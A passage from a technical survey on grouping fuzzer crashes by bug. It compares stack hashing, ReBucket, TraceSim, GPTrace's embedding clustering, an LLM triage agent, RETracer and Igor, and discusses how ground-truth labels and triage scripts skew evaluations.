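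About 20% of duplicated bugs stayed open for more than 150 days, compared with about 10% of the others. Part of this difference arises because Mu and colleagues counted a bug as open until its last title closed. The delay between closing the first title and closing the last is more informative, because a fix already existed once the first had closed. This delay was under 50 days for 80% of the duplicated bugs but more than 200 days for 5%. Some titles closed late because they had no input that reproduced the crash, so syzbot couldn't test whether the fix had worked. Others had to wait for a maintainer to close them by hand.

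For 16.6% of the duplicated bugs, the titles had entirely different sets of maintainers, so different people may have been working on the same fault. Five kernel specialists needed an average of eight hours to thoroughly diagnose each of 120 sampled duplicates. The study doesn't measure how many hours were wasted on duplicate work.

The specialists reproduced 109 of these bugs and investigated why each had several titles. In about half, different inputs had reached the faulty code by different routes or in different circumstances. Other causes were thread timing, memory state, kernel version and the choice of sanitizer. In 7%, the compiler had merged a small function into its caller in one build but not another, so the same line of code appeared under two function names.

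Splitting can also lead to a wrong fix. In one case, syzbot first reported that `hidraw_ioctl`, a kernel function for input devices such as keyboards, read past the end of a block of memory. The maintainers merged a patch that limited how much data the function copied. The real fault was that the function was using memory the kernel had already freed. A smaller object had since taken over that space, and the read ran past its end. A report under another title, from a different sanitizer, correctly identified a use after free in the same function. The developers realised only later that both titles described one bug and that their first diagnosis was wrong.

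These reports all date from before syzbot loosened its grouping rule in 2021. The new rule would probably have grouped the two `hidraw_ioctl` reports, so the share of duplicates may be lower now.

Nobody has measured the effect of wrong merges in the same way. Mu and colleagues left them out because syzbot reports the remaining bug again after developers fix the first one. Herter and colleagues similarly argue that fewer groups are preferable because an overlooked bug will probably reappear in a later round of fuzzing and fixing.

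The argument holds as long as there is a later round of testing. When a security firm tests a program once and delivers a list, a bug merged into another bug's group can remain in the released software. A surplus group takes up at most a few hours of a specialist's time, but an overlooked vulnerability can do far more harm. A team can reduce the risk with little effort by rerunning every saved input in a group after fixing the bug. Any input that still crashes the program either triggers another bug or shows that the fix is incomplete.

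### Where the known bugs come from

The scores depend on the accuracy of the ground truth. Replaying crashes on later versions, as in the cxxfilt experiment, provides real bugs in the proportions in which a fuzzer finds them, but it relies on the patches and on sanitizers, which don't catch every error. Klees and colleagues warn that they may have mistaken an accidental change for a fix, or overlooked several fixes in one change. They argue that small corrections wouldn't affect their main result, which is plausible when the inflation is 66 times or more. Such errors matter much more in a comparison between two good grouping methods.

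Checking against a patch can also go wrong when one input triggers two bugs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, found an input that crashed cxxfilt through endless recursion in one function. After they applied the patch for that bug, the same input caused endless recursion in a different function because of a separate bug. A script that checks only whether the patched program still crashes would wrongly classify the input as unrelated to the first bug. They suggest also checking whether the crashing function has changed.

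For the Linux kernel, developers' records already link crashes to patches. According to *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026), syzbot has recorded more than 7,000 fixed bugs. The kernel's policy of one patch per bug makes these records unusually reliable, and Mu and colleagues found no patch in their sample that fixed several bugs. However, the records linked to the wrong patch for 5 of the 109 bugs they reproduced.

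Such records also leave out bugs that developers haven't fixed. Of the 8,071 entries that syzbot had collected by November 2020, including invalid ones, only the 2,526 fixed ones could serve as ground truth. Bugs that are hard to diagnose are probably under-represented among the fixed ones, and they may also be the hardest to group.

Planting bugs avoids the need for later fixes. In the benchmark LAVA-M, a tool inserts artificial bugs into existing programs. Each bug prints its own message before the program crashes, so the label for each crash is certain, but the bugs are easy to find and don't resemble real ones. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published from 2018 to 2023 and found that 17% still used LAVA-M. Only 4% used Magma, which puts real, previously fixed bugs back into recent versions of programs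 and adds a check that detects when an input triggers one. RevBugBench restores bugs by undoing the developers' fixes. In all three benchmarks, a fuzzer may also find bugs that nobody planted, and those crashes still need sorting.

Labels in such collections can be wrong too. Herter and colleagues used a set of 344,502 crashing inputs with 61 labels, based on Magma and another benchmark. Earlier users had found that some labels shared a root cause. Herter and colleagues found another label whose inputs were all copies of inputs under two other labels. Merging and removing labels left 54, and crashes for four of those no longer reproduced. With the original labels, a method would have lost points for correctly grouping crashes from one bug that had different labels.

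They also had to rename all the input files, which were in folders named after their bugs. File names sometimes appear in stack traces, so a method that reads traces could have used them to identify the bugs.

### How triage scripts change fuzzer comparisons

Errors in sorting crashes affect researchers as well as developers, because researchers use the same methods to decide which fuzzer is better. Kim, Choi and colleagues studied this problem for directed fuzzers, which try to reach a chosen place in a program instead of exploring all of it. Researchers usually compare directed fuzzers by how long each one takes to trigger a known bug, so they need a script to identify which crashes count as that bug. The study covered five directed fuzzers and 12 known bugs, with 160 runs of up to 24 hours for each pairing of fuzzer and bug.

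One of the bugs was in a program that reads Flash files. The program takes a number from the file and uses it to count through an array without checking the array's size. Depending on the memory layout, it can crash on any of several lines in two functions. The public bug report shows a crash on only one of these lines, line 17 in the study's simplified code. The next table gives the median time to find the bug, in seconds, for three versions of the script that accept different lines.

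| Fuzzer | Line 17 only | Lines 17 to 20 | Lines 10, 12 and 17 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLGo | 1,418 | 167 | 159 |
| Beacon | 1,069 | 177 | 155 |
| WindRanger | 487 | 174 | 155 |
| SelectFuzz | 1,777 | 218 | 200 |
| DAFL | 1,218 | 103 | 93 |

With the narrowest script, WindRanger is by far the fastest and DAFL is third, but DAFL is the fastest with either of the other two scripts. Like a hash that includes line numbers, the narrowest script wrongly splits one bug into several, and it then counts only one of them.

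Sorting by patch can mislead just as badly. The developers of cxxfilt first fixed its endless recursion with a patch that missed some cases, and later added a second patch. When the script used only the first patch, DAFL appeared to find the bug in 63 of 160 runs, and the other four fuzzers in 8 to 16 each. When it used both patches, the other four found the bug in at least 158 runs each, and DAFL in 71, the fewest of the five.

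Readers of fuzzing papers often can't check for such effects. Kim, Choi and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on directed fuzzers. Nine named their method for sorting crashes, and only five described it in enough detail to repeat it.

Counting "unique" crashes can also reverse the ranking of two fuzzers. Schloegel and colleagues re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for programs that use too much memory. On three programs, MemLock found many more crashes that were "unique" by AFL's measure than AFL did. After sorting the crashes with a developer's patch and by hand, they counted three bugs for MemLock and four for AFL.

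Kim, Choi and colleagues recommend publishing the complete sorting script and using benchmarks that contain an explicit check for each bug. In the Flash program, a check before each array access could compare the position with the array's size, and so detect the bug when the program goes wrong, whichever line it crashes on afterwards. Someone has to understand a bug before they can write its check, so these checks are useful for testing grouping methods but not for sorting new crashes.

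## Merging groups whose crash reports are similar

A stack hash treats two traces as either equal or different, so bug B in cxxfilt was split across 362 hashes. Microsoft spent ten years repairing such splits with hand-written rules.

### Microsoft's grouping rules

Windows Error Reporting collects crash reports from users' computers. It had collected about a billion by the time *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) described it. When a program crashes, the user's computer first computes a label from the program's name and version, the module that failed and the position of the failing instruction in that module. For over 90% of reports, the system already has enough data about the error and needs only the label. Otherwise it can request a small memory dump, and a server program applies about 500 rules to the dump to assign the crash to a final group.

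Some rules split groups, such as one that separates invalid reads from invalid writes. Others join groups, such as one that replaces the exact instruction with the name of its function. The most important rules choose which frame to blame. They give functions that never cause a crash, such as `memcpy`, a priority of 0. The kernel gets 1, core drivers 2, other operating-system code 3 and most other code 4, while a frame that called a failed assertion gets 5. The rules then blame the innermost frame with the highest priority. Unlike a list of functions to ignore, this method still identifies a frame when the whole trace is system code.

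Many bugs were still split across groups. In a test version of Office 2010, 30.6% of PowerPoint's reports were in a secondary group, for a bug that already had a main group. Another 6.2% were alone in their groups. Glerum and colleagues counted these lone reports as errors too, because in their experience a real bug always occurs more than once. That is reasonable for software with thousands of users, but not for fuzzing, where only one or two inputs may trigger a real bug, as with G in cxxfilt.

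Wrong merges were much less common. When the team improved its rules and reran them on stored kernel crashes, at most 3.7% of any month's reports changed groups. That figure includes only the mistakes that the newer rules could detect.

Sometimes the stack trace did not include the faulty code. Microsoft once received many reports of invalid pointers in Windows' own event-tracing code. Of the affected computers, 96% ran one particular driver from another company, far more than the driver's market share, and that company then found the bug in its code. A fuzzing campaign has no such population of computers to compare, so it depends more on the reports themselves.

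### Scoring how similar two traces are

The simplest score is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another, and for stack traces each step changes a whole frame. In the earlier example, `format` and `trim` each corrupt a string and `output` later crashes on it. Suppose the program can also reach `format` by a longer route, through `k` and `f`:

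```
      first bug, via g   first bug, via k and f   second bug
#0    output             output                   output
#1    prepare            prepare                  prepare
#2    format             format                   trim
#3    g                  f                        h
#4    main               k                        main
#5                       main
```

Turning the first trace into the second takes two edits, replacing `g` with `f` and inserting `k`. Turning the first into the third also takes two, replacing `format` with `trim` and `g` with `h`. No threshold on the edit distance can therefore group the two `format` crashes without including the `trim` crash. The location of the differences is more useful, because the two `format` crashes differ only in the functions that led to `format`, while the `trim` crash differs in the buggy function itself.

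Dang, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft built this clue into a method that they published as *ReBucket* (2012). It rests on two observations: the function at fault is usually near the top of the trace, and matching functions in two traces of one bug are usually at similar depths. The similarity of two traces C1 and C2 is

```
                max over L of  Σ  e^(-c·min(p1, p2)) · e^(-o·|p1 - p2|)
                              f in L
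sim(C1, C2) =  ---------------------------------------------------------
                              Σ  e^(-c·j)
                            j = 0..l
```

L is a sequence of frames that occur in both traces in the same order. For each frame f in L, p1 and p2 are its positions in the two traces, counted from 0 at the top. The number c sets how quickly a match loses value further down, and o sets the penalty for a match at different depths. The bottom sum, in which l is the number of frames in the shorter trace, scales the result so that it cannot exceed 1. (It has one term more than the shorter trace has frames, so even identical traces score a little below 1. The figures below leave out that term.)

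With c and o both set to 0.5, the two crashes from `format` have a similarity score of 0.88, and the first of them scores 0.75 against the crash from `trim`. A threshold between these values separates the bugs.

ReBucket then puts every crash in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar members, where distance is 1 minus similarity. Merging stops when the two closest groups are more than a threshold d apart. A crash can therefore join a group only if it is similar enough to every crash already there.

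ReBucket sets c, o and d using crashes that developers have already sorted. It tries c and o from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and d from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which makes about 44,500 combinations, and keeps the one with the best F-measure. Dang and colleagues report that the results were much worse with fixed values for every product, such as 0 for both c and o.

They tested the method on five Microsoft products, with an average of 1,198 reports each, whose bugs developers had confirmed. They used the first 20% of the reports to learn the values and the rest for testing. The table shows averages over the five products. Prefix Match counts how many frames two traces share from the top before the first difference. Crash Graph merges all the traces in a group into one graph and compares the graphs.

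| Method | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Error Reporting | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ReBucket | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Prefix Match | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Crash Graph | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

ReBucket considerably improved inverse purity but slightly reduced purity. One bug in Microsoft Access had 37 reports. ReBucket put 36 of them in one group and one in another, while the existing rules split them into 10 groups and Prefix Match split them into 33. Crash Graph also made two groups, but one of them contained 158 unrelated crashes. On the product where ReBucket had its lowest purity, 0.83, the existing rules had a slightly better F-measure.

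The weighting fails when the fault lies deep in the trace. Two Microsoft Visio crashes had the same eleven innermost frames and a similarity score of 0.927, but they came from different bugs, in the functions in the twelfth frame. Dang and colleagues estimate that such cases affect fewer than 5% of traces. A Microsoft product team reviewed 20 of ReBucket's groups and found 14 of them very meaningful.

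### Learning which frames are informative

Position isn't the only guide to a frame's value. A function that appears in nearly every trace, such as a logging routine or a framework's main loop, says little about the bug wherever it stands. Vasiliev, Koznov and colleagues (2020), in *TraceSim*, therefore combine position with rarity. Their method, built for Java programs at the software company JetBrains, gives each frame f at position i a weight:

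```
w(f)   = (1 / i^α) · sigmoid(β · (IDF(f) - γ))
IDF(f) = log(number of traces / number of traces that contain f)
```

The first factor falls with depth. The second depends on how rare the frame is among all stored traces. IDF is 0 for a frame in every trace and about 6.9 for a frame in one trace out of a thousand, and the sigmoid function turns it into a value between 0 and 1. TraceSim then computes an edit distance in which inserting or deleting a frame adds its weight to the distance and replacing one frame with another adds both weights. The similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the total weight of the two traces.

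An automatic search chooses α, β and γ so that the scores best separate pairs of crashes that developers have labelled as the same bug from pairs they have labelled as different bugs. Scoring by rarity largely replaces the lists of ignored functions described earlier, and nobody has to update it by hand when a new library is added.

The test used 6,431 pairs of crash reports from JetBrains, 3,087 of them labeled duplicates based on how developers had handled them. The measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen duplicate pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of different bugs. Guessing gives 0.5. TraceSim reached 0.79, ReBucket 0.70, plain edit distance 0.68 and Prefix Match 0.58. TraceSim fell to 0.69 without the rarity factor and to 0.76 without the position factor, so rarity mattered more.

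These scores are modest partly because the test was hard. JetBrains' system groups most reports automatically, and the labelled pairs came from the minority that developers sorted by hand. ReBucket may also have been at a disadvantage because the test used a public reimplementation instead of Microsoft's own code.

A method that scores the similarity of two traces also needs a way to compare a trace with a group. Most methods find the most similar trace and put the new crash into its group, according to *Aggregation of Stack Trace Similarities for Crash Report Deduplication* (2022). One misplaced trace can then cause similar crashes to be misplaced too. That paper's method instead combines the similarities to all traces in the group with the group's size and the times of the crashes. The transformer model in *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* likewise scores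 pairs first and then ranks the existing groups for each new report.

All of these methods learn from crashes that somebody has already sorted. Companies with years of user reports have many sorted crashes, but a fuzzing campaign on a new program has none. ReBucket can start with guessed values and adjust them later, but the campaign may be over by then.

### GPTrace: comparing reports by their embeddings

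Herter and colleagues' GPTrace uses a language model to turn each crash report into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts have similar lists. It then groups crashes whose embeddings are close together. It does not need any already sorted crashes from the program under test.

GPTrace first cleans the reports. Some traces contain thousands of copies of one frame, so it keeps only the topmost copy. It also makes a second version of each trace without the functions' arguments. It strips the AddressSanitizer report of the stack trace, which it already has, and the printed map of memory around the error. After this, crashes that share all three texts need only one entry.

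The embedding model then computes a separate vector for the full trace, the short trace and the sanitizer report. GPTrace scales each vector to length 1 and adds the three:

```
v(crash) = v_full/|v_full| + v_short/|v_short| + v_report/|v_report|
```

Scaling prevents one text from dominating the sum. Adding the vectors strengthens any feature that appears in more than one text, so function names, which appear in both versions of the trace, get extra weight. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the model in the main test, produces 3,072 numbers per text. GPTrace keeps only the first 64, because clustering works poorly with very long vectors and the model is trained to put the most important information first. GPTrace also scales the final sum to length 1, then measures the straight-line distance between crashes.

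#### Clustering by density

Nobody knows in advance how many bugs a campaign has found, so GPTrace uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups. It looks for regions where points lie close together and marks isolated points as noise. As *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains, every point has a core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. For two points p and q, the algorithm uses

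```
max{ core(p), core(q), d(p, q) }
```

where d is the ordinary distance. A point in a sparse region is therefore far from everything, even from its nearest neighbour. The algorithm connects all points by the shortest possible tree of links and removes the links from longest to shortest, so one large cluster gradually breaks into smaller ones. From this hierarchy it selects the most stable clusters. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) defines stability by adding up, over the points in a cluster, the range of densities at which each point belongs to it.

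A bug may have only one crashing input, so Herter and colleagues set k to 1 and the smallest cluster size to 2. With k = 1, a point's core distance is never larger than its distance to any other point, so the formula reduces to d(p, q) and no longer protects against noise. Two distant crashes can then end up in one group if a chain of intermediate crashes connects them. ReBucket's rule about the least similar members prevents this.

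Such low settings also produce many tiny clusters. GPTrace avoids them by using Malzer and Baum's variant, which stops splitting clusters below a distance threshold ε. Suppose six crashes lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30. With ε = 2, the groups are {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11} and the lone crash at 30. With ε = 9, the first two groups merge.

#### Choosing the threshold

GPTrace tries many values of ε. It clusters the crashes at both ends of a range of distances, skips the range if the results are the same, and otherwise divides it in half and repeats. The tree of links doesn't depend on ε, so the slowest step runs only once. GPTrace then selects one of the results:

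1. Keep at most ten clusterings with the best validity score, all within 20% of the highest. This score, DBCV, compares the density inside clusters with the density between them.
2. Of these, keep the ones whose persistence is within 20% of the highest. Persistence measures the range of distances over which the clusters stay the same.
3. Of the rest, take the clustering with the fewest groups, counting each noise point as a group.

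None of these steps uses the known bugs. But Herter and colleagues mention that clusterings with higher persistence came closer to the ground truth, so they evidently used labelled crashes when designing the rule. If those crashes came from the test programs, the results below are somewhat inflated.

### How well GPTrace works

The test covered 327,071 stack traces and 325,044 sanitizer reports from 14 C and C++ programs with 50 known bugs. GPTrace averaged 98% purity, 94% inverse purity and a 94% F-measure. Crashwalk, the tool that hashes whole stack traces, scored 98%, 69% and 76%. Igor and DeFault, two methods that compare whole executions, also had lower F-measures than GPTrace on the same data. The table shows seven of the programs and the totals.

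| Program | Bugs | GPTrace groups | GPTrace F-measure | Crashwalk groups | Crashwalk F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| char2svg | 6 | 8 | 99% | 67 | 73% |
| libxml2 reader | 1 | 1 | 100% | 99 | 20% |
| pdfimages | 4 | 5 | 98% | 21 | 90% |
| sox (mp3) | 7 | 9 | 98% | 18 | 98% |
| sox (wav) | 5 | 8 | 71% | 15 | 71% |
| tiffcp | 6 | 6 | 89% | 12 | 76% |
| xmllint | 8 | 22 | 68% | 825 | 28% |
| All 14 programs | 50 | 75 | 94% (average) | 1,213 | 76% (average) |

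The improvement comes entirely from splitting bugs less often. A developer who reads one crash per group would read 75 crashes instead of 1,213, a large saving even though xmllint alone accounts for 825 of Crashwalk's groups.

Four of the 14 programs have only one bug, so any grouping of their crashes has perfect purity. Without those four programs, the average F-measure is 92% for GPTrace and 79% for Crashwalk, a gap of 13 points instead of 18.

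Herter and colleagues' scores per bug don't fully support their conclusion that developers can examine a single crash from each group without missing a bug. On average, each bug shared a group with 0.7 other bugs under GPTrace and with 0.5 under Crashwalk. On tiffcp, GPTrace found exactly six groups for six bugs, but purity was only 85%, so the groups did not match the bugs one to one. Crashwalk also had a purity of 85% on tiffcp, with twice as many groups. Some different bugs in tiffcp apparently produce identical traces, so a better comparison of traces can't separate them.

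#### Where it fails

On xmllint, GPTrace made 22 groups for 8 bugs. The crashing inputs produce long call sequences that differ only slightly, even between bugs. The result also depended on almost every design choice. Leaving out either the short traces or the sanitizer reports put all the crashes into one group, as did replacing HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, an older algorithm that uses one fixed density everywhere.

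The embedding models disagreed as well. NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 and the smaller stella_en_1.5B_v5 both produced a single group for xmllint. On average, NV-Embed-v2 matched OpenAI's model with an F-measure of 94%, and the smaller model reached 92% but also merged the two bugs in pdftotext and the three in tiff2pdf. These failures don't show in the averages, and a team with a new program has no ground truth to reveal them. Running two models and examining the crashes on which they disagree would be a quick check, since each local model sorted the whole set in about 40 minutes on a machine with a powerful graphics processor.

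The failure on sox with wav files has a different cause. GPTrace made 8 groups for 5 bugs. No group mixed bugs, but inverse purity was only 56%. Crashwalk did about as well. K-means, an algorithm that divides points among a chosen number of centres, reached an inverse purity of 99% with 6 groups on the same vectors. The embeddings therefore contained the information needed to group the crashes, but density-based clustering failed to use it. K-means was worse on average, with an F-measure of 89%, and it split the single bug in exif into 20 groups.

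GPTrace uses three separate texts, but giving the model only the complete sanitizer report, including its stack trace, yielded a slightly higher average F-measure of 95%. Herter and colleagues still prefer the full method because the simpler one put all of xmllint's crashes into one group. The single report is a reasonable starting point for a team that wants to try the idea.

All 14 programs are well-known open-source projects, so the embedding models have probably seen their source code in training, and perhaps discussions of the same bugs. Renaming the input files doesn't remove that knowledge. Results could be worse on private programs or on programs in languages other than C or C++. Testing on bugs found after the models were trained would settle part of this question.

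GPTrace is also less convenient than a hash while a campaign is running. It can clean and embed each crash as it arrives, but the final clustering needs all of them, and rerunning it with new crashes may change earlier groups. A team that tracks bugs by group would then have to match old groups to new ones.

### Comparing each crash with earlier reports

Embeddings compare how two reports look, but a language model that can run code can investigate each crash and compare the explanations. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (Green, Brown and Le Goues, 2026) describes STITCH, a system that uses this approach and tests C and C++ libraries without human help. In STITCH, a language model writes short pieces of code that each call one library function, and a fuzzer assembles them into test programs.

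When a test program crashes, a triage agent tries to find out why. The agent removes code, simplifies arguments, recompiles and reruns the program to see which parts are necessary to trigger the crash. It then writes a report with the probable root cause, a shortened test program and a severity grade. It keeps all its earlier reports, and if a new crash seems to have the same cause as one of them, it marks the new crash as a duplicate.

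This could join crashes that no comparison of traces would, such as the three crashes from `open_record`, if the agent identified the early free each time. But a mistaken explanation in an early report remains in the history, and later crashes from a different bug may seem to match it, a risk the other methods don't have.

Green and colleagues ran STITCH on 1,365 open-source projects, and it set up 915 of them. It produced 4,556 reports and marked 1,185 of them (26%) as duplicates, whereas 72% of crash reports for JetBrains' IntelliJ Platform are duplicates. The share in STITCH is probably lower because a second agent changes the fuzzer's instructions after a crash, so that the same bug doesn't keep stopping the search. STITCH may also have missed many duplicates, and the counts aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

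The paper doesn't report how often the agent's duplicate marks are right. In the comparison with other tools on 33 benchmark programs, the researchers manually sorted the remaining crashes by location and root cause, so the bug counts from that comparison don't test the agent's grouping.

Green and colleagues reviewed 170 reports and submitted 131 to 102 projects. Developers have fixed 73 of these bugs and rejected 3 reports as invalid, which shows that the selected reports mostly described real faults. These outcomes provide only limited, indirect evidence about the grouping, because most projects received only one report and their developers had no second report to recognise as a duplicate. Nobody has reported how many of the 1,185 crashes marked as duplicates were separate bugs.

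The agent could be tested directly on the labelled crashes that Herter and colleagues used. It works on short test programs, so it would first need a way to handle input files. The result would also raise the same doubt as GPTrace's, because a model's explanation of a crash in libxml2 may come from the published fix in its training data.

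## Finding which crashes share a cause

A crash report describes only the moment when the program failed, so even a good comparison of reports groups some different bugs together and splits some single bugs into several groups. But a fuzzer also saves the input, so a tool can rerun the program, record what it does, simplify the run or even change the code. Microsoft could not do this with its users' crashes, but its engineers found a way to work out some of what happened before a crash from the contents of memory alone.

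### Tracing a bad value backwards

The reports that Microsoft receives contain no input to rerun. They contain a memory dump, which holds the processor's registers, the stack and sometimes other parts of memory at the moment of the crash. Cui, Peinado and colleagues (2016), in *RETracer*, automate what a developer would do with a dump, which is to find the value that caused the crash and work out where it came from. A short chain of functions shows the idea:

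```
f()        { T p;  p.field = NULL;  g(&p); }
g(T *q)    { h(q->field); }
h(int *r)  { *r = 0; }              // crashes here
```

RETracer starts with the register that held the bad address and steps backwards through the machine instructions. When an instruction copied the value from somewhere else, the tool traces that location instead, and at the start of a function it moves on to the caller. Here the value leads back from `h` through `g` to `f`, which set it to null, so RETracer blames `f` and groups the crash with others blamed on the same function. The reasoning is that the function that first obtained a bad value should have made sure it was correct.

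Running a program destroys information. After an instruction sets a register to zero, the dump no longer shows what that register held before. RETracer recovers some overwritten values by also reading each function forwards. If the code copied register R1 to R0 and then overwrote R0, R1 may still hold the old value. Where the tool can't recover an address, it stops and blames a function nearer the crash.

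Cui and colleagues tested RETracer on 140 bugs that developers had fixed in Windows and Office. They counted a blamed function as correct if the fix changed that function, another function in its class, or a function it called. RETracer was wrong for 22 bugs, and Microsoft's earlier tool, which chose a frame by fixed rules, was wrong for 73. For 11 of the 22, the fix was in a function that was not on the stack at the crash, as in the `open_record` example.

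RETracer might still group the `open_record` crashes correctly. If `main` gets the pointer from `open_record` and passes it to the three functions that crash, RETracer would blame `main` all three times. That is the wrong function, but the crashes would be in the same group. The group would also include crashes from any other bad pointer that `main` obtained and passed on. The test on 140 bugs doesn't show how often this happens, because it checks only the function blamed for each bug, not the resulting groups.

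RETracer became Microsoft's main tool for sorting crashes in February 2015. On 3,000 random crashes, it took a median of 1.1 seconds per crash and at most 44.8 seconds. In one period it found a function to blame for 48% of 590,282 reports. Most of the others were exceptions it can't analyse because they didn't come from an invalid memory access. The earlier tool had ignored a Windows locking function where Internet Explorer was crashing, and had scattered millions of crashes over many groups. After RETracer grouped them together, engineers traced them to malware that misaligned the stack when it unloaded itself.

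A fuzzing team could use the same method, but it can get better evidence by rerunning the input and recording the whole execution.

### How Igor reduces and compares crashes

A full recording contains too much. Fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, so two inputs that trigger the same bug may otherwise do very different things. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Igor*, describe a tool of the same name that first strips each crash down to the code it needs and only then compares crashes. It works in six steps:

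1. Hash the whole stack trace of every crash, and keep at most 50 varied inputs for each hash.
2. Shrink each input with afl-tmin, AFL's tool for removing bytes from a crashing file.
3. Fuzz each input for 15 minutes, looking for a version that crashes in the same place but executes less code.
4. Record which blocks of code the simplest version executes, and turn the record into a graph.
5. Compute how similar each pair of graphs is.
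6. Cluster the crashes several times with different numbers of groups, and keep the best result.

Thinning the inputs by stack hash is fairly safe because different bugs seldom share a complete stack trace. In this data, 6 of 71 pairs of bugs did. Thinning reduced about 254,000 inputs to 5,531.

Shrinking the file is not enough, because a shorter file doesn't necessarily mean a simpler run. For one bug in OpenSSL's x509 program, afl-tmin removed 41% of the bytes on average but reduced the number of edges executed by only 5%. Some shortened files made the program execute more edges than the originals did.

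Step 3 therefore turns the usual fuzzing loop around. The fuzzer, called IgorFuzz, keeps a changed input only if the program still crashes and one of two conditions holds:

- the run avoids at least one edge that the earlier run took, even if it takes some new ones, or
- the run takes some edges fewer times and none more often.

The first condition lets a run get slightly longer temporarily, which helps the search escape dead ends. At the end, IgorFuzz selects the input that takes the fewest edges among those that crash at the original site. Keeping the crash site fixed also helps keep the search from drifting to another bug. About 2% of the searches hit a different bug along the way, but no final input triggered one.

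In the graph, each node is a block of code and each edge joins two blocks that ran one after the other. Igor leaves out system libraries and any code the sanitizer ran after the crash. A loop gives the same nodes and edges whether it runs ten times or a thousand, while the plain list of blocks would get longer with each pass.

To compare graphs, Igor uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, a method that counts matching neighbourhoods. Suppose three reduced runs look like this, with each letter standing for a block:

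```
run 1:   A → B → C → D → E
run 2:   A → B → C → D → F
run 3:   A → B → G → D → E
```

Run 1 shares four of its five blocks with run 2 and four with run 3. The kernel then relabels each block with its own name and those of its neighbours, so C in run 1 becomes "C, next to B and D". After relabelling, run 1 shares three labels with run 2 (those of A, B and C) but only two with run 3 (those of A and E). Over both rounds, run 1 matches run 2 on 7 of 10 labels and run 3 on 6. Each further round extends the neighbourhoods by one step. The score therefore depends on how the blocks connect as well as on which blocks ran.

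Igor groups the crashes with spectral clustering, which requires the number of groups in advance. It tries every number from 2 to 16 and chooses the one with the highest silhouette score, which compares each crash's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. This score doesn't exist for a single group, so Igor always produces at least two groups, even if all the crashes come from one bug. If hashing whole stack traces gives fewer groups than Igor does, the user should use the hash groups. The silhouette score also tends to favour too few groups, so Igor clusters a second time when the crashes have more than 20 different stack traces.

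### Two tests of Igor

Jiang and colleagues tested Igor on 39 bugs in 10 programs and obtained 48 groups. Igor split some bugs across groups and merged others. Two programs, xmllint and char2svg, account for 22 of the groups but only 13 of the bugs. The other eight programs have 26 groups for 26 bugs, even though pdftoppm's three bugs ended up in two groups and tiffcp's five bugs ended up in six.

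Igor's F-measure averaged 93% over the ten programs and would have been 89% without the 15 minutes of fuzzing. The fuzzing helped greatly on tiffcp, where it cut 17 groups to 6, and somewhat on pdfimages and char2svg, but it made almost no difference on the other seven programs.

When Herter and colleagues tested GPTrace, they reran Igor on the same collection of crashes and got much weaker results. Igor's average purity was 78%, its inverse purity 83% and its F-measure 72%. The table compares the two tests on the nine programs that appear under the same name in both.

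| Program | Jiang: bugs | Groups | F-measure | Herter: bugs | Groups | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| char2svg | 5 | 8 | 79% | 6 | 3 | 34% |
| pdfimages | 3 | 3 | 100% | 4 | 6 | 78% |
| pdftoppm | 3 | 2 | 80% | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| sox (mp3) | 4 | 4 | 100% | 7 | 2 | 51% |
| sox (wav) | 4 | 4 | 100% | 5 | 2 | 68% |
| tiff2pdf | 3 | 3 | 98% | 3 | 2 | 56% |
| tiffcp | 5 | 6 | 99% | 6 | 6 | 89% |
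| x509 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| xmllint | 8 | 14 | 77% | 8 | 4 | 76% |

Jiang and colleagues left out four programs that had only one bug, where Igor is at a disadvantage. That choice doesn't explain the gap, because in the rerun Igor did better on the programs with one bug (83% on average) than on the others (68%).

The two studies used different inputs and labels, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. Jiang and colleagues scored 5,531 inputs. Herter and colleagues estimate close to 4,000 processor hours for the fuzzing step, or about 16,000 inputs at 15 minutes each. Herter and colleagues also counted more bugs in several programs, partly because Jiang and colleagues had dropped two bugs whose recordings exceeded 10 GiB per input.

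In the rerun, Igor usually made too few groups, such as two for the seven bugs in sox (mp3) and three for the six in char2svg, an error that the second round of clustering should correct. Jiang and colleagues also recommend checking a plot of the crashes and clustering again if a group has visible gaps. Herter and colleagues mention using the recommended 15 minutes and the fallback to stack hashes, but not a second round or a manual check. If they left these out, the rerun shows how Igor performs without an expert, and Jiang's figures show what its developers can achieve with it on programs they know well. A team with a new program should expect results closer to the rerun's.

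Herter and colleagues also tested DeFault, which compares crashing runs with ordinary ones. For each block of code, it calculates how much knowing that the block ran helps predict whether the program crashed, and it groups crashes by the most informative blocks in their traces. DeFault's source code isn't public, so they wrote their own version from the published description. Their version averaged 82% purity, 97% inverse purity and an 82% F-measure.

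That F-measure is better than Crashwalk's, but DeFault made only 28 groups for 50 bugs. A developer who read one crash per group would find at most 25 of the bugs, since some programs had more groups than bugs. With Igor's 40 groups, the maximum is 34. On sox (wav), DeFault put all five bugs into one group and still scored 93%, for the same reason as the single group on xmllint. Crashwalk's many groups take far longer to read, but the developer would miss fewer bugs.

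### Rare bugs

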